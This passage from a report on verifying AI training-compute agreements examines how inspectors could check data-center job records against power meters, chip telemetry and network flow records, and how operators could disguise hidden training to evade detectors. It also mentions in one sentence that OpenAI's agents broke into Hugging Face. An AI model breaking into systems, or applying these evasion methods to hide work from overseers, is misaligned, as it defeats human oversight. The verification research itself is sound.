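A third approach keeps the data from human readers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that record a cryptographic fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. An auditor could later pick a fingerprint and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it for compliance without revealing it. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard.

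Such facilities are not ready. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. If an agreement let data centers keep running, inspectors would have to start with something like the reading room.

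### What AI-assisted review could add

AI models can read code and logs far faster than people can, so inspectors could use them to examine many more records. A model could search for training code inside a job labeled as inference, or match step numbers across thousands of output files to find the pieces of a divided run. Dean and Larsen already expect companies to classify their own workloads with a mixture of AI and human judgment.

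One recent investigation gives an idea of the cost. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR's inquiry used $400,000 worth of AI tokens. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI paid for them. Spread over 299 selected records, the same sum would be about $1,300 each, far less than the roughly $1.15 million the banned run would cost. But inspectors who depend on the inspected party for their AI budget are not fully independent, so an agreement should provide separate funding for the reviews.

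AI review would help less with the problem of recognition. If the operator knew which model the inspectors used, it could revise its disguise until it got past the model, or plant misleading comments in the code. A single model would also tend to repeat the same mistake across records, and when it did, drawing more records would add little. Inspectors could use several models from different developers and have people recheck a random sample of the results. They would also have to run the models on site, since no state would send its secret code to a foreign company's servers. Openly available models would suit this best.

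### How nuclear inspectors audit facility records

The IAEA manual sets out which checks inspectors make in full and which they make on a sample. Several of these checks have a close equivalent in a data center.

| Nuclear inspectors' check | How many items | Nearest equivalent for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Check the arithmetic of the facility's totals | All | Add up the GPU-hours again |
| Compare the records with reports sent to the IAEA | All | Compare job records with the operator's declaration |
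| Check individual entries against source data | Usually a sample | Check jobs against code, output and invoices |
| Count the items | All or a sample | Count the chips |
| Test items roughly, for example by tipping a container to judge its weight | A sample | None for past computing |
| Measure items precisely | A sample | None for past computing |

Nuclear inspectors can safely assume that they will recognize a false item if the falsification is large, because they can physically test the material. According to NEI Magazine, they can measure the material in a container to within 1 to 10 percent with neutron or gamma-ray detectors, and to within 0.1 to 1 percent with laboratory analysis. Even the least precise of these tests would show that a container that should hold uranium is empty.

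The IAEA also compares what a state declares with what its own inspectors find and with outside information, such as news reports and satellite images. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) credits this cross-checking with making the system work. She reviews 24 IAEA tools and finds that some could be adapted for AI. For example, data centers could submit confidential hardware lists modeled on the inventories of nuclear facilities. She rates this idea as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the authority to demand such lists.

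A more basic difference is that uranium is still there when the inspectors arrive, so they can weigh it in December to check an entry from June. They cannot measure a chip's computing after the job ends, so to check an entry about past work, they need a measurement that was taken while the job was running and that the operator could not rewrite afterwards.

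## Checking records against power data

Electricity readings come closest to meeting that need, because a busy AI chip draws several times as much power as an idle one, whatever the operator writes in the job record. Data centers measure power at several points between the grid and the chip, and the operator usually controls every meter except the one the electricity company uses for billing.

### Where the meters are and who controls them

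| Meter | What it covers | Who usually controls it | How long readings usually last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | The whole site, with cooling and offices | The electricity company | Often years, as averages over 15 minutes to an hour |
| Building distribution | One hall or group of racks | The operator, or its landlord | The owner decides |
| Rack | The servers in one cabinet | The operator | The operator decides |
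| Server | One machine, with its fans and processors | The operator | The operator decides |
| Chip | One GPU | Whoever runs the server's software: the operator, or a bare-metal tenant | That party decides |

Utility meter readings are the hardest power data for an operator to falsify, because the electricity company holds them. They are less independent when the inspected party is a state, since many states own their electricity companies or could give them orders. Some large AI sites generate part of their own power, so inspectors would also need records of the generators' output or of fuel purchases. If several operators share a building, the utility meter may measure only their combined use.

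The inner meters give more detail, but no published survey seems to cover how long data centers keep the readings. Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring program, deletes its data after 15 days unless the site changes the setting. With that default, inspectors who arrived on December 5 would find no readings from before November 20, and so none from the twelve-day run, which ended on November 14. Longer storage would be cheap, since a year of second-by-second telemetry from the 10,000-chip facility would fit on a few hard drives.

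### Predicting a site's load from its job records

To compare job records with a meter, inspectors first work out how much power the recorded jobs should have used. For each hour, they count the servers that were busy or idle according to the records and apply a typical power figure to each group:

predicted load = (busy servers × busy power + idle servers × idle power + network and storage) × allowance for cooling and losses

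For example, a job on 8,192 H100s, which fill 1,024 servers, should draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW) before cooling. Nvidia rates each chip at up to 700 watts, so the chips together draw up to 5.7 MW. Lei and colleagues put the chips' share of power in such servers at about 60 percent, which brings the total to 9.6 MW. Nvidia's rating for its own eight-chip server, 10.2 kilowatts, gives a total of 10.4 MW. Cooling and electrical losses might add another 10 to 40 percent at the utility meter, depending on the building and the weather. A meter on the circuits that feed the servers avoids most of that uncertainty.

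Rated power is only a rough guide to how much power chips draw. The chips that Lei and colleagues monitored used 41.6 percent of the energy they would have used at their rated power. The study's figures for longer jobs imply that a chip with a program loaded but doing almost nothing drew about half as much power as an active one, and a chip with no program loaded drew about a fifth as much. Two jobs that ran on identical chips for the same length of time could therefore use very different amounts of energy.

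Inspectors would do better with typical figures for each kind of work. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of similar programs to predict how much power a GPU program would draw. The mean error was 4 percent in tests on 11 programs, each of which was left out of the comparison data. At a large site, some of the errors for individual programs would cancel out, but errors that affect every server in the same direction, such as a wrong figure for idle power, would not. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a whole AI site's load with its job records, so 4 percent is only a plausible working figure.

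### How large a hidden job would stand out

If the operator of the 10,000-chip facility deleted the record of the twelve-day run and entered its 2,000 chips as idle, the records would describe 1,000 busy servers and 250 idle ones. Assuming a busy server draws 9.3 kilowatts and an idle one a quarter of that, the predicted load would be 9.9 MW. Because all 1,250 servers were actually busy, the meter would show 11.7 MW. The excess of 1.75 MW would last for twelve days and equal 18 percent of the predicted load, far more than a 4 percent error could explain.

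The table shows how many chips recorded as idle could run at full power without their extra power draw exceeding the prediction error, and how soon those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP at half speed. An operator willing to take longer could use fewer chips, and more chips could be hidden at a larger site.

| Site | Full load before cooling | Prediction error | Chips hidden by the error | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
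|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 11.7 MW | 4% | 530 | 44 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 11.7 MW | 1% | 130 | 175 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 117 MW | 4% | 5,300 | 4.4 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 117 MW | 1% | 1,300 | 18 days |

At the larger site, even a 1 percent error would be enough to hide the banned run. Inspectors would have to check separate halls or rows of racks, where the same run makes up a larger share of the load, but the operator controls the meters there.

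The timing of changes in load can reveal more than the average load. When 250 servers start work together, the load rises by 1.75 MW within minutes, and it falls by the same amount when they stop. Readings every 15 minutes are frequent enough to show both steps. Inspectors can match each large step to the start or end of a recorded job and ask about any step that has no match. This avoids most of the uncertainty about cooling and idle power, which usually change more slowly. The method works best at sites where a few large jobs dominate, because the load at a site that serves customers rises and falls all day. An operator that expected the check could avoid large steps by starting and stopping the work gradually.

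Total power can expose a deleted job, but it is much less effective against the other two ways of falsifying the records, which are filling the gap with invented customer jobs and relabeling the training run as inference. In both cases, the records still show that the chips were busy, which matches the power data.

### Slurm's energy figure

Slurm can also store an energy figure for each job, in a field called ConsumedEnergy, if the site turns this on and chooses a source for the readings. SchedMD's manual page *acct_gather.conf* describes one option that reads the GPUs and another that reads the server's management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the machine. With the management controller, the site also sets how often Slurm takes a reading.

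Inspectors need to know whether the site's power data came from the servers or the chips. For the twelve-day run at full rated power, the servers' readings would total about 2.4 × 10^12 joules and the chips' readings about 1.5 × 10^12.

SchedMD warns that the figure reflects a job's real consumption only if the job had exclusive use of its servers. If two jobs share a server, a reading for the whole server does not show how much energy each used, and adding up their figures could count the same energy twice. The Exclusive field shows whether a job had its servers to itself. Large training jobs usually have exclusive use, and the submit command in the sample record specifies it, so the energy figure should be meaningful for the jobs that matter most.

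An inspector can divide a job's recorded energy by its GPU-hours to get the average power per chip. For the twelve-day run, the servers averaged about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. If the chips had sat idle for half of that time, as an operator might claim, the average would be much lower. However, the operator's staff can edit the energy field, so inspectors should add up the recorded energy of all jobs and compare the total with the reading from a meter that the operator does not control.

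### Why energy does not give a count of operations

These comparisons assume that the declared jobs drew a normal amount of power. An operator that expected an inspection could run the declared jobs on less energy than inspectors assume and use the difference for hidden work. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the clock speed, and the operator controls all three.

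Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could escape a perfect power meter in this way. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides:

energy limit = h × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) ÷ lowest cost of a hidden operation + allowance for uncertain idle power

capacity limit = (1 − h) × speed of hidden work relative to declared work

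Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. More declared work gives the operator more energy to divert but leaves less free time on the chip. On an Nvidia A100, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden operation used as little as 0.51. The worst case is h = 0.42, where the energy and time limits both allow hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's full 16-bit capacity. This figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster number format.

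That is an upper bound, and real schedules may never reach it. To test how much work an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41 percent of the machine's capacity.

Inspectors with more information could lower the bound:

| What inspectors know or assume | Largest hidden share |
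|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| They also rerun the declared work and measure its energy | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured language-model workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The 34 percent figure also requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed during the original run, and no independent method of reading that speed is ready for use. If inspectors don't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound near 100 percent.

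The calculation covers one chip, and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version for a whole site. If the 5.9 percent applied to the 100,000-chip site over 90 days, it would leave room for about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 45 times the treaty's limit. Other signals might narrow the range. The online post *Flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an attempt to estimate training FLOP from power, memory use and traffic between chips, so far on two older Nvidia V100s.

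The energy bound assumes that the operator planned its declared work around the meter. An operator would have had no reason to do that before anyone proposed inspections. Simple load prediction may therefore work better on records from before an agreement than on records made under one.

### Can power show what kind of work ran?

During training, power rises and falls in a repeating pattern because each phase of the training cycle uses the arithmetic units and memory differently. Inference usually lacks this pattern. In 2026, three studies tested whether software could recognize training, including disguised training, from such signals.

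| Study | Signal | Hardware | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings, once a second | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million readings a second | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, 200,000 readings a second | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Did not test the one that was hardest in the other studies |

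**Readings from the chip.** In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings from Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. The chips report these readings, which include power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without slowing the work. A classifier (a program that learns categories from labeled examples) sorted 30-second windows of the readings into training and everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the examples, the classifier still sorted that model's ordinary jobs almost perfectly.

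They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise altered how hard the chip worked, reduced its memory use, imitated other programs or mixed training with inference. To simulate a disguise that was new to inspectors, the researchers left one family at a time out of the training data. Detection averaged 92 percent across all families, or 95 percent without those designed by someone who had studied the classifier. It was lowest, at 43 percent, for a disguise that mixed a large amount of inference with a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model.

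All of this depends on genuine readings, and an operator that controls the software could replace them with readings from an innocent job. The study therefore assumes protections that today's chips do not provide: a readout that the operator cannot alter, signed telemetry, and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal from a researcher who had built a classifier of this kind, warns that weaknesses in Nvidia's software and in the operating system could let someone insert false readings. The follow-up project uses physical sensors.

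Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, classified workloads from power measurements without relying on the chip's software. They clamped a current probe around the cables that supply one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software updated the parameters.

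Another 680 recordings tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For each disguise, the researchers used a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught training at least 99 percent of the time for three of the disguises. The exception was again light training mixed with inference, which it caught 48 to 88 percent of the time. Detection rose to at least 98 percent after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power. They wrote that rule after studying the disguise, so the result shows that defenders can respond to a disguise they know, but a new one might need a new rule.

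In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson built a detector using examples of declared work only (a chatbot reading prompts, a chatbot writing answers, and an idle chip), with no examples of training. The detector flagged anything that didn't look like declared work. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, whether or not the training was disguised in one of five ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

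The detector's weak point is the reference recording of the declared work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the detector raises the alarm almost constantly while that work runs, and they soon notice the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector learns to accept training and doesn't raise the alarm. Training in about 5 percent of the windows that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide one of the test runs completely. Inspectors can test the detector by running training themselves, but Kimpson found that ordinary training still set off the alarm in this case, so the test has to resemble the disguised work.

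Inspectors would therefore need to watch the operator make reference recordings on several days. With a recording from only one day, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. An alarm also does not prove that anyone trained a model, because the detector almost always flagged undeclared work unrelated to AI.

### Should inspectors assume that the cheater knows the detector?

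In the fifth round, Rahman and Tajdari gave their evader full access to the classifier. Before they retrained the classifier, the evader avoided detection up to 94 percent of the time. They call such access a "disaster scenario" for governance, comparable to a developer infiltrating the inspection agency and stealing its software. On this view, 43 percent is the result after a serious security failure, and inspectors who keep their methods secret should do much better.

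*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that an agreement between rival states would give a cheater a copy of the detector, because neither side would accept accusations from a detector it could not examine. The essay proposes publishing the method and keeping secret only when measurements are taken and which samples are chosen. Detection would then have to rely on physical signs that are expensive to remove. The essay adds that the expense may not deter an actor with motives other than profit, who may accept slower training.

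The essay has the better argument for treaties. A state accused of cheating would want to see how inspectors reached their conclusion, and if it could not, it could dismiss the finding as invented. A cloud provider that watches its own tenants has no duty to explain its detector and can change the software whenever it likes. Plans for treaty inspections should use the results against an informed evader, which are 43 percent for the light-training disguise and 87 percent for full training, both after the classifier had learned from other attacks of the same type. Kimpson did not test an operator that adapted to his detector, so his 99.9 percent is probably too optimistic for this purpose.

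An operator has to choose a disguise while the job is running, so it cannot tailor that disguise to a detector that does not exist yet. Inspectors can therefore apply new detectors to stored power readings from old jobs, provided someone other than the operator holds the readings. An operator that holds them can study the detector first and then edit the readings until they pass. Keeping measurement times secret does not help with past jobs, because inspectors can only use readings that were already taken.

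### From one chip to a whole site

None of the three studies tested more than eight chips at once, and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, another 2026 study, also used a single GPU. Large training runs may well be easier to recognize than small ones, since thousands of chips work in step. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips. However, a site runs many jobs at once, and a site meter measures their combined power.

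Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulations to test whether power data can reveal AI training. In large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Because the pace drifts, the researchers used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a changing frequency. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

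The simulated operator knew the detector and its settings. Its best disguise hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise needed 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Kimpson and colleagues point out that batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth away the signal, and sites may install them anyway to protect the grid. Other work with a regular cycle could cause false alarms. In the simulation, one large run used 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power, whereas the twelve-day run would make up about a fifth of the load at the 10,000-chip facility and 2 percent at the 100,000-chip site, so a meter for the whole site might well miss it.

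These results come from a model of a data center's power use, because companies do not publish detailed measurements from real data centers. They show what might work, but detection rates could be quite different at a real site.

The ordinary training in the three chip studies was mostly pretraining or fine-tuning, in which a program learns from existing examples. None of the studies describes a test of reinforcement learning. Much of a reinforcement learning run is genuine inference, so a detector that looks for frequent parameter updates may have more trouble identifying it as training.

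### From live measurements to stored records

The methods that best resist forgery need equipment that was not installed when past jobs ran. Electrical current probes also produce too much data to store for every chip. At 10 million readings a second and two bytes per reading, a probe on one chip produces 20 megabytes a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that they could keep one reading in 256 with little loss of accuracy, but at that rate 10,000 chips would still produce nearly 70 terabytes a day.

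Utility billing readings exist for past months, but they are averaged over 15 minutes, which erases a cycle that lasts one second. In the simulation, even taking one reading a second cut detection to 33 percent. The method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing readings can therefore show roughly how much power a site used last month and when large jobs started and stopped, but not whether those jobs were training.

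Stored chip telemetry is the most promising source for checking records of past jobs. Lei and colleagues' cluster stored readings every second, the same rate that Rahman and Tajdari used. A twelve-day job contains about 35,000 half-minute windows per chip, so inspectors could ignore occasional classifier errors and look at the overall pattern. This would not correct an error that the classifier makes throughout a particular kind of job. Nobody appears to have tried this method on an operator's old logs.

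The operator could also have altered those logs, but an outside meter limits the changes it could hide. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with a plug-in meter during 49 runs on a desktop computer. For ordinary work, each extra watt that the chip reported came with about 0.97 extra watts at the plug. Some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, which raised the plug meter's reading but was not included in the chip's. In a data center, inspectors could add up the stored readings from every chip and compare the total with the building or utility meter. The totals would not match if the operator had replaced busy chips' readings with idle ones, but this check would miss readings copied from an inference job with the same average power.

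A fast meter on the building's supply would fill part of this gap for future jobs at little cost. Inspectors would need to install it between any batteries and the servers. At 20 readings a second, the rate in the main simulation, one meter produces about 7 megabytes a day, so inspectors could store years of readings themselves.

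## Checking records against network data

Network data can often show whether 2,000 busy chips are working on one training run or on hundreds of small jobs, which a site's power meter cannot show. Machines that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while machines on separate jobs usually exchange very little.

### Which network records exist

The Japanese cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe has one network for traffic between chips and a physically separate one for files. Each server has eight ports on the chip network, which together can send 400 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 2.5 seconds. Operators cannot store everything the chips send, so they keep summaries.

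| Record | What it shows | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch byte counters | Total data through each port | The operator | A running total until a reset; stored readings as the operator decides |
| Network-card byte counters | Total data in and out of each card | Whoever runs the server's software | The same |
| Flow records | Which address sent how much to which other address, and when | The operator | The operator decides |
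| Storage traffic | How much each server read and wrote | The operator | The operator decides |
| Internet traffic logs | Data entering and leaving the site | The operator and its internet carrier | Billing totals often for years; detailed logs vary |

Nobody seems to have published a survey of how long AI data centers keep these records. Prometheus would keep counter readings for 15 days by default, and China's six-month rule covers network logs. A useful summary would take up very little storage. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 512-chip training job at Alibaba Cloud, each network card exchanged data with only nine others. If all 10,000 cards at the facility in the running example did the same, hourly totals for each pair that exchanged data would take up about 200 megabytes a day.

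Byte counters are less informative. On the Japanese cluster, Konishi and colleagues could not attribute the switches' byte counts to individual jobs because the stored figures combined all the traffic in a large section of the network. One job's figures included a nearby job's traffic, and for a job that spanned both sections, only one section's counts were available.

A counter can still help when the stored readings are gone. It usually keeps adding until someone restarts the machine or resets the counter, so inspectors should read every counter as soon as they arrive. The counter on a server that was supposedly idle for a month should not show thousands of terabytes sent.

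### Why training leaves a pattern

In most large runs, many copies of the model train at once on different examples. Each copy works out its own adjustments to the parameters, and the copies must combine these into a single update before the next training step. A common method is the ring all-reduce, which *Symphony* (2026) explains step by step. Each of K participants divides its update into K equal pieces and passes pieces to its neighbor in a ring. For the first K − 1 rounds, each participant adds what it receives to its own numbers and passes on the sum. The finished pieces then travel around the ring for another K − 1 rounds until everyone has all of them. Since each participant sends one piece per round:

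data sent by each participant = 2 × (K − 1) ÷ K × size of the update

For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, the update is 140 GB. With two participants, each would send 140 GB; with eight, each would send 245 GB; and with hundreds, each would send nearly 280 GB. At four bytes per parameter, these data sizes double.

A chip with 80 GB of memory cannot hold such a model, so developers split it across chips. They often divide each layer among the eight chips in a server, and may also put different layers on different servers, which is called a pipeline. Each chip then combines its part of the update only with those of the chips that hold the same part in other copies of the model. The figures for the twelve-day run on 250 servers would be as follows.

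| Servers per copy of the model | Copies | Each chip sends per step | Each server sends per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 35 GB | 279 GB |
| 2 | 125 | 17 GB | 139 GB |
| 5 | 50 | 6.9 GB | 55 GB |
| 10 | 25 | 3.4 GB | 27 GB |

Liu and colleagues report that a step on their platform typically takes about 30 seconds. At that pace, with two servers per copy, each server would send about 17 TB an hour and 4,800 TB over the twelve days. Many runs have shorter steps, so their servers would send more.

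Splitting the model also creates traffic. The chips that share a layer exchange data constantly, but usually within one server, where the network's switches cannot count it. Servers in a pipeline pass each other intermediate results called activations. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives their size as the number of tokens times the model's width times the bytes per value. For a model 8,192 values wide, that is 16 kilobytes per token. If the run processed 8 million tokens per step, each of the 125 copies would pass about 1 GB forward and a similar amount back, far less than the 139 GB each server sends to combine updates.

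Pipeline exchanges can also take more communication time than combining updates across copies of the model. Konishi and colleagues profiled a 175-billion-parameter benchmark run with a 16-stage pipeline and only four copies of the model. Pipeline exchanges took 91 percent of the communication time, and combining updates took 4 percent. Inspectors should therefore look for any heavy, regular traffic between servers.

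*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that the way a developer splits a model across chips determines which chips exchange data. Inspectors could therefore use the operator's declared split to work out the expected pairs, without running the model, and compare them with the flow records. Ordinary cloud traffic is much more random from moment to moment than training traffic, according to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026).

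### Matching traffic to job records

The main check takes the machines that exchanged heavy traffic in a given hour and asks whether the job records place them in the same job:

1. Take one hour of flow records from the chips' network, leaving out storage, logins and monitoring.
2. Link any two network cards that exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. Put all cards connected by a chain of links into one group. Most pairs in a large run never exchange data directly. *Rail-only* (2023) calculated that over 99 percent of chip pairs carry no traffic.
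4. Merge groups that cover exactly the same servers. A run often uses several parallel rings, one for each network card in a server, and these can look like separate groups.
5. Look up every server in the job records for that hour and compare.

A cloud platform has used similar steps since October 2024 to find faults in tenants' training jobs without seeing their code or settings. Its tool, described in *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), sorted 2,880 chips into 19 jobs from one minute of flow records, and the tenants confirmed that the result was correct. The platform was built for training and its users were not trying to hide anything, so the result does not show how well the method would work at a site that mixes training with inference or where users hide what they are running.

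The comparison in step 5 has four main outcomes.

| Flow records | Job records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 250 servers | One job on those servers | The records agree, though the label may be false |
| One group of 250 servers | Many small jobs | One run entered as many |
| One group of 250 servers | Idle or under repair | A deleted or unrecorded run |
| No heavy traffic | One job on 250 servers | Many independent programs, an idle job or missing flow records |

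Suppose the operator recorded the twelve-day run as 25 jobs on ten servers each. Each entry would show 23,040 GPU-hours, too few to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP even at full 8-bit speed. Inspectors who examined only the largest jobs would skip all 25. If the entries were true, the flow records should show no group larger than ten servers. A single group of 250 servers that exchanged data every 30 seconds for twelve days would be very hard to explain as 25 separate jobs.

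Setting the threshold in step 2 too high can split one job into separate groups. In the example with two servers per copy, pipeline traffic comes to roughly 130 GB an hour in each direction, so a threshold of 1 TB an hour would exclude it and split the run into two groups of 125 servers. If the threshold is too low, one stray transfer can join two unrelated jobs. Inspectors could try several thresholds on jobs they have already confirmed and use the one whose groups best match those jobs.

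The check also misses a run split into consecutive jobs, because those jobs never exchange data over the chips' network. Storage traffic can reveal the connection. Developers regularly save the partly trained model in case of a fault, and the Japanese cluster's designers planned for a 70-billion-parameter training job to write several terabytes every hour. If one job ends with a large write and the next begins by reading the same amount, inspectors should ask whether the second continued the first.

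Flow records may also show how much training a job did. Jiang and colleagues used bursts of traffic to reconstruct the timing of each training step, with an error of at most 0.3 percent in a test on 1,024 chips. Inspectors could count the steps and compare the total with the operator's account of the run. This would help expose a declared run that finished early and left time for another.

If only byte counters survive, the timing of changes in them may still show which machines worked together. Liu and colleagues used per-second readings to group network cards by the rhythm of their traffic. They already knew which cards belonged to each job and wanted to find those with matching roles. The method would therefore need testing before inspectors used it to discover jobs. Readings taken once a minute would be too coarse to separate 30-second steps, but they would still show 250 servers repeatedly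 stopping and restarting at the same time.

### Can network data expose a false label?

Inspectors could use flow records to test the claim that job 704211, "chat-inference", ran several hundred copies of a chatbot. Independent copies don't need to combine updates, so traffic linking 250 servers into a single group would count strongly against the claim.

Heavy traffic alone does not prove training, because a large model may need several servers to answer one request. *Towards Training Private LLMs* (2026) explains that when chips share each layer during inference, they must exchange results at every layer for every token. Engineers at Meta report in *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) that one common type of exchange during inference moves a few megabytes at a time. At 3 megabytes per exchange, two exchanges in each of 60 layers, and 20 tokens a second, the total would be 26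 TB an hour, which is more than each server sends in the training example.

Inspectors would do better to look at the timing of the traffic and the size of the groups of chips that communicate with one another. Inference produces a constant stream of small messages, whereas training produces large bursts at regular intervals as chips combine their updates. An inference service also tends to consist of many small groups, each running its own copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training, for example by letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another while limiting their outside connection to a rate that is fast enough for text but too slow for training updates. Inspectors could use flow records to check whether a declared inference service had stayed within such a limit.

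Reinforcement learning would be harder to classify because it includes so much inference, but the servers that produce trial answers need updated parameters as training proceeds. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each transfer would be about 140 GB per copy, unless the developer compressed it or sent only the changes. Repeated transfers of that size from a training job to servers supposedly handling customer requests would suggest that both were part of the same training run.

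### Traffic in and out of the site

Internet carriers hold records that the operator cannot edit, but these cover only traffic that crosses the site boundary. Training data is hard to recognize in that traffic. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3 would take up about 60 TB as plain text, at roughly four bytes per token. A link of 100 gigabits per second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data center, could transfer that much in less than an hour and a half. The operator could also have copied the data to the site months before the training run or carried it in on drives.

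A finished model is even easier to miss, because the 140 GB file would leave over the same link in 11 seconds. Traffic into and out of a data center is normally encrypted, so a carrier could see the transfer's size and destination but not its contents.

Total outgoing traffic is a better test of whether a site served customers. Chatbots often send each token in its own message, which adds about 200 bytes of overhead. Cankaya and colleagues assume up to 2,000 tokens per chip per second for a fully loaded service. At that rate, 2,000 chips would send about 69 TB a day. A real service might send far less, because its load varies and it may put several tokens in each message, but even 1 percent of that rate would come to 8 TB over twelve days. If the carrier's records showed almost no outgoing traffic, the operator would have to explain where the answers went. It might say that its own staff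 or programs used them inside the site, and inspectors could then ask for records of that use.

An operator that expected this check could send meaningless data during the run. Seferis and Fist list fake internet traffic among the ways to make training look like inference. The operator could not add fake traffic to a carrier's records afterwards, so the check should work best on jobs that ran before an agreement.

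Training shared between sites would normally be conspicuous in network traffic. If two sites each held half the copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, they would have to send each other at least 140 GB per step, which with 30-second steps is a continuous 37 gigabits per second in each direction. Seferis and Fist point out that a training run usually doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world, so regular exchanges between two possible training jobs are grounds for inspection. They would treat two jobs as one if the traffic between them exceeded a threshold based on the size of a leading model and the expected number of updates, but set much lower for safety.

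However, developers can reduce this traffic by combining updates less often. The 500-fold reduction researchers have achieved with small models would cut the average rate from 37 gigabits per second to about 75 megabits per second, which an ordinary office connection could carry. Nobody has publicly shown that a reduction this large works for a leading model, but an agreement with a low limit would also have to prevent smaller runs.

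The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found a related weakness in its own draft treaty, which treats chips as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second or if they work on a task together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that someone could still hide thousands of chips at small sites below the registration limit and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Its simulations suggest that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. Traffic at one site might lead inspectors to the others, although private network tunnels and decoy traffic would make that harder.

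Traffic between sites can also be innocent. Meta runs training jobs across several data-center buildings, and engineers are working on training over long-haul optical links (*MatchRDMA*, 2026). Large companies often control the fiber between their sites, in which case no outside carrier has a record of the traffic. Inspectors would then have to compare the operator's records from both ends.

### How an operator could weaken the evidence

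Encryption does little to hide a run from the main check, which uses only addresses, times and amounts of data. Reducing the traffic hides a run better. *SCAPE* (2026) is one of several recent efforts to train language models with much less communication. If the twelve-day run sent 500 times less data, each server's hourly traffic would drop from 17 TB to about 33 GB. Inspectors could lower their threshold and add up traffic over a day instead of an hour, but this would produce more false links. The run would still need to save its progress, so storage traffic might reveal it.

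Some training produces no traffic on the main network. The 72 chips in a GB200 NVL72 exchange data through links inside one rack. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so a single rack running at half speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over four months without sending an update to another rack. To detect this, inspectors would need to get readings from the rack's internal switches or examine every job that used a whole rack for months.

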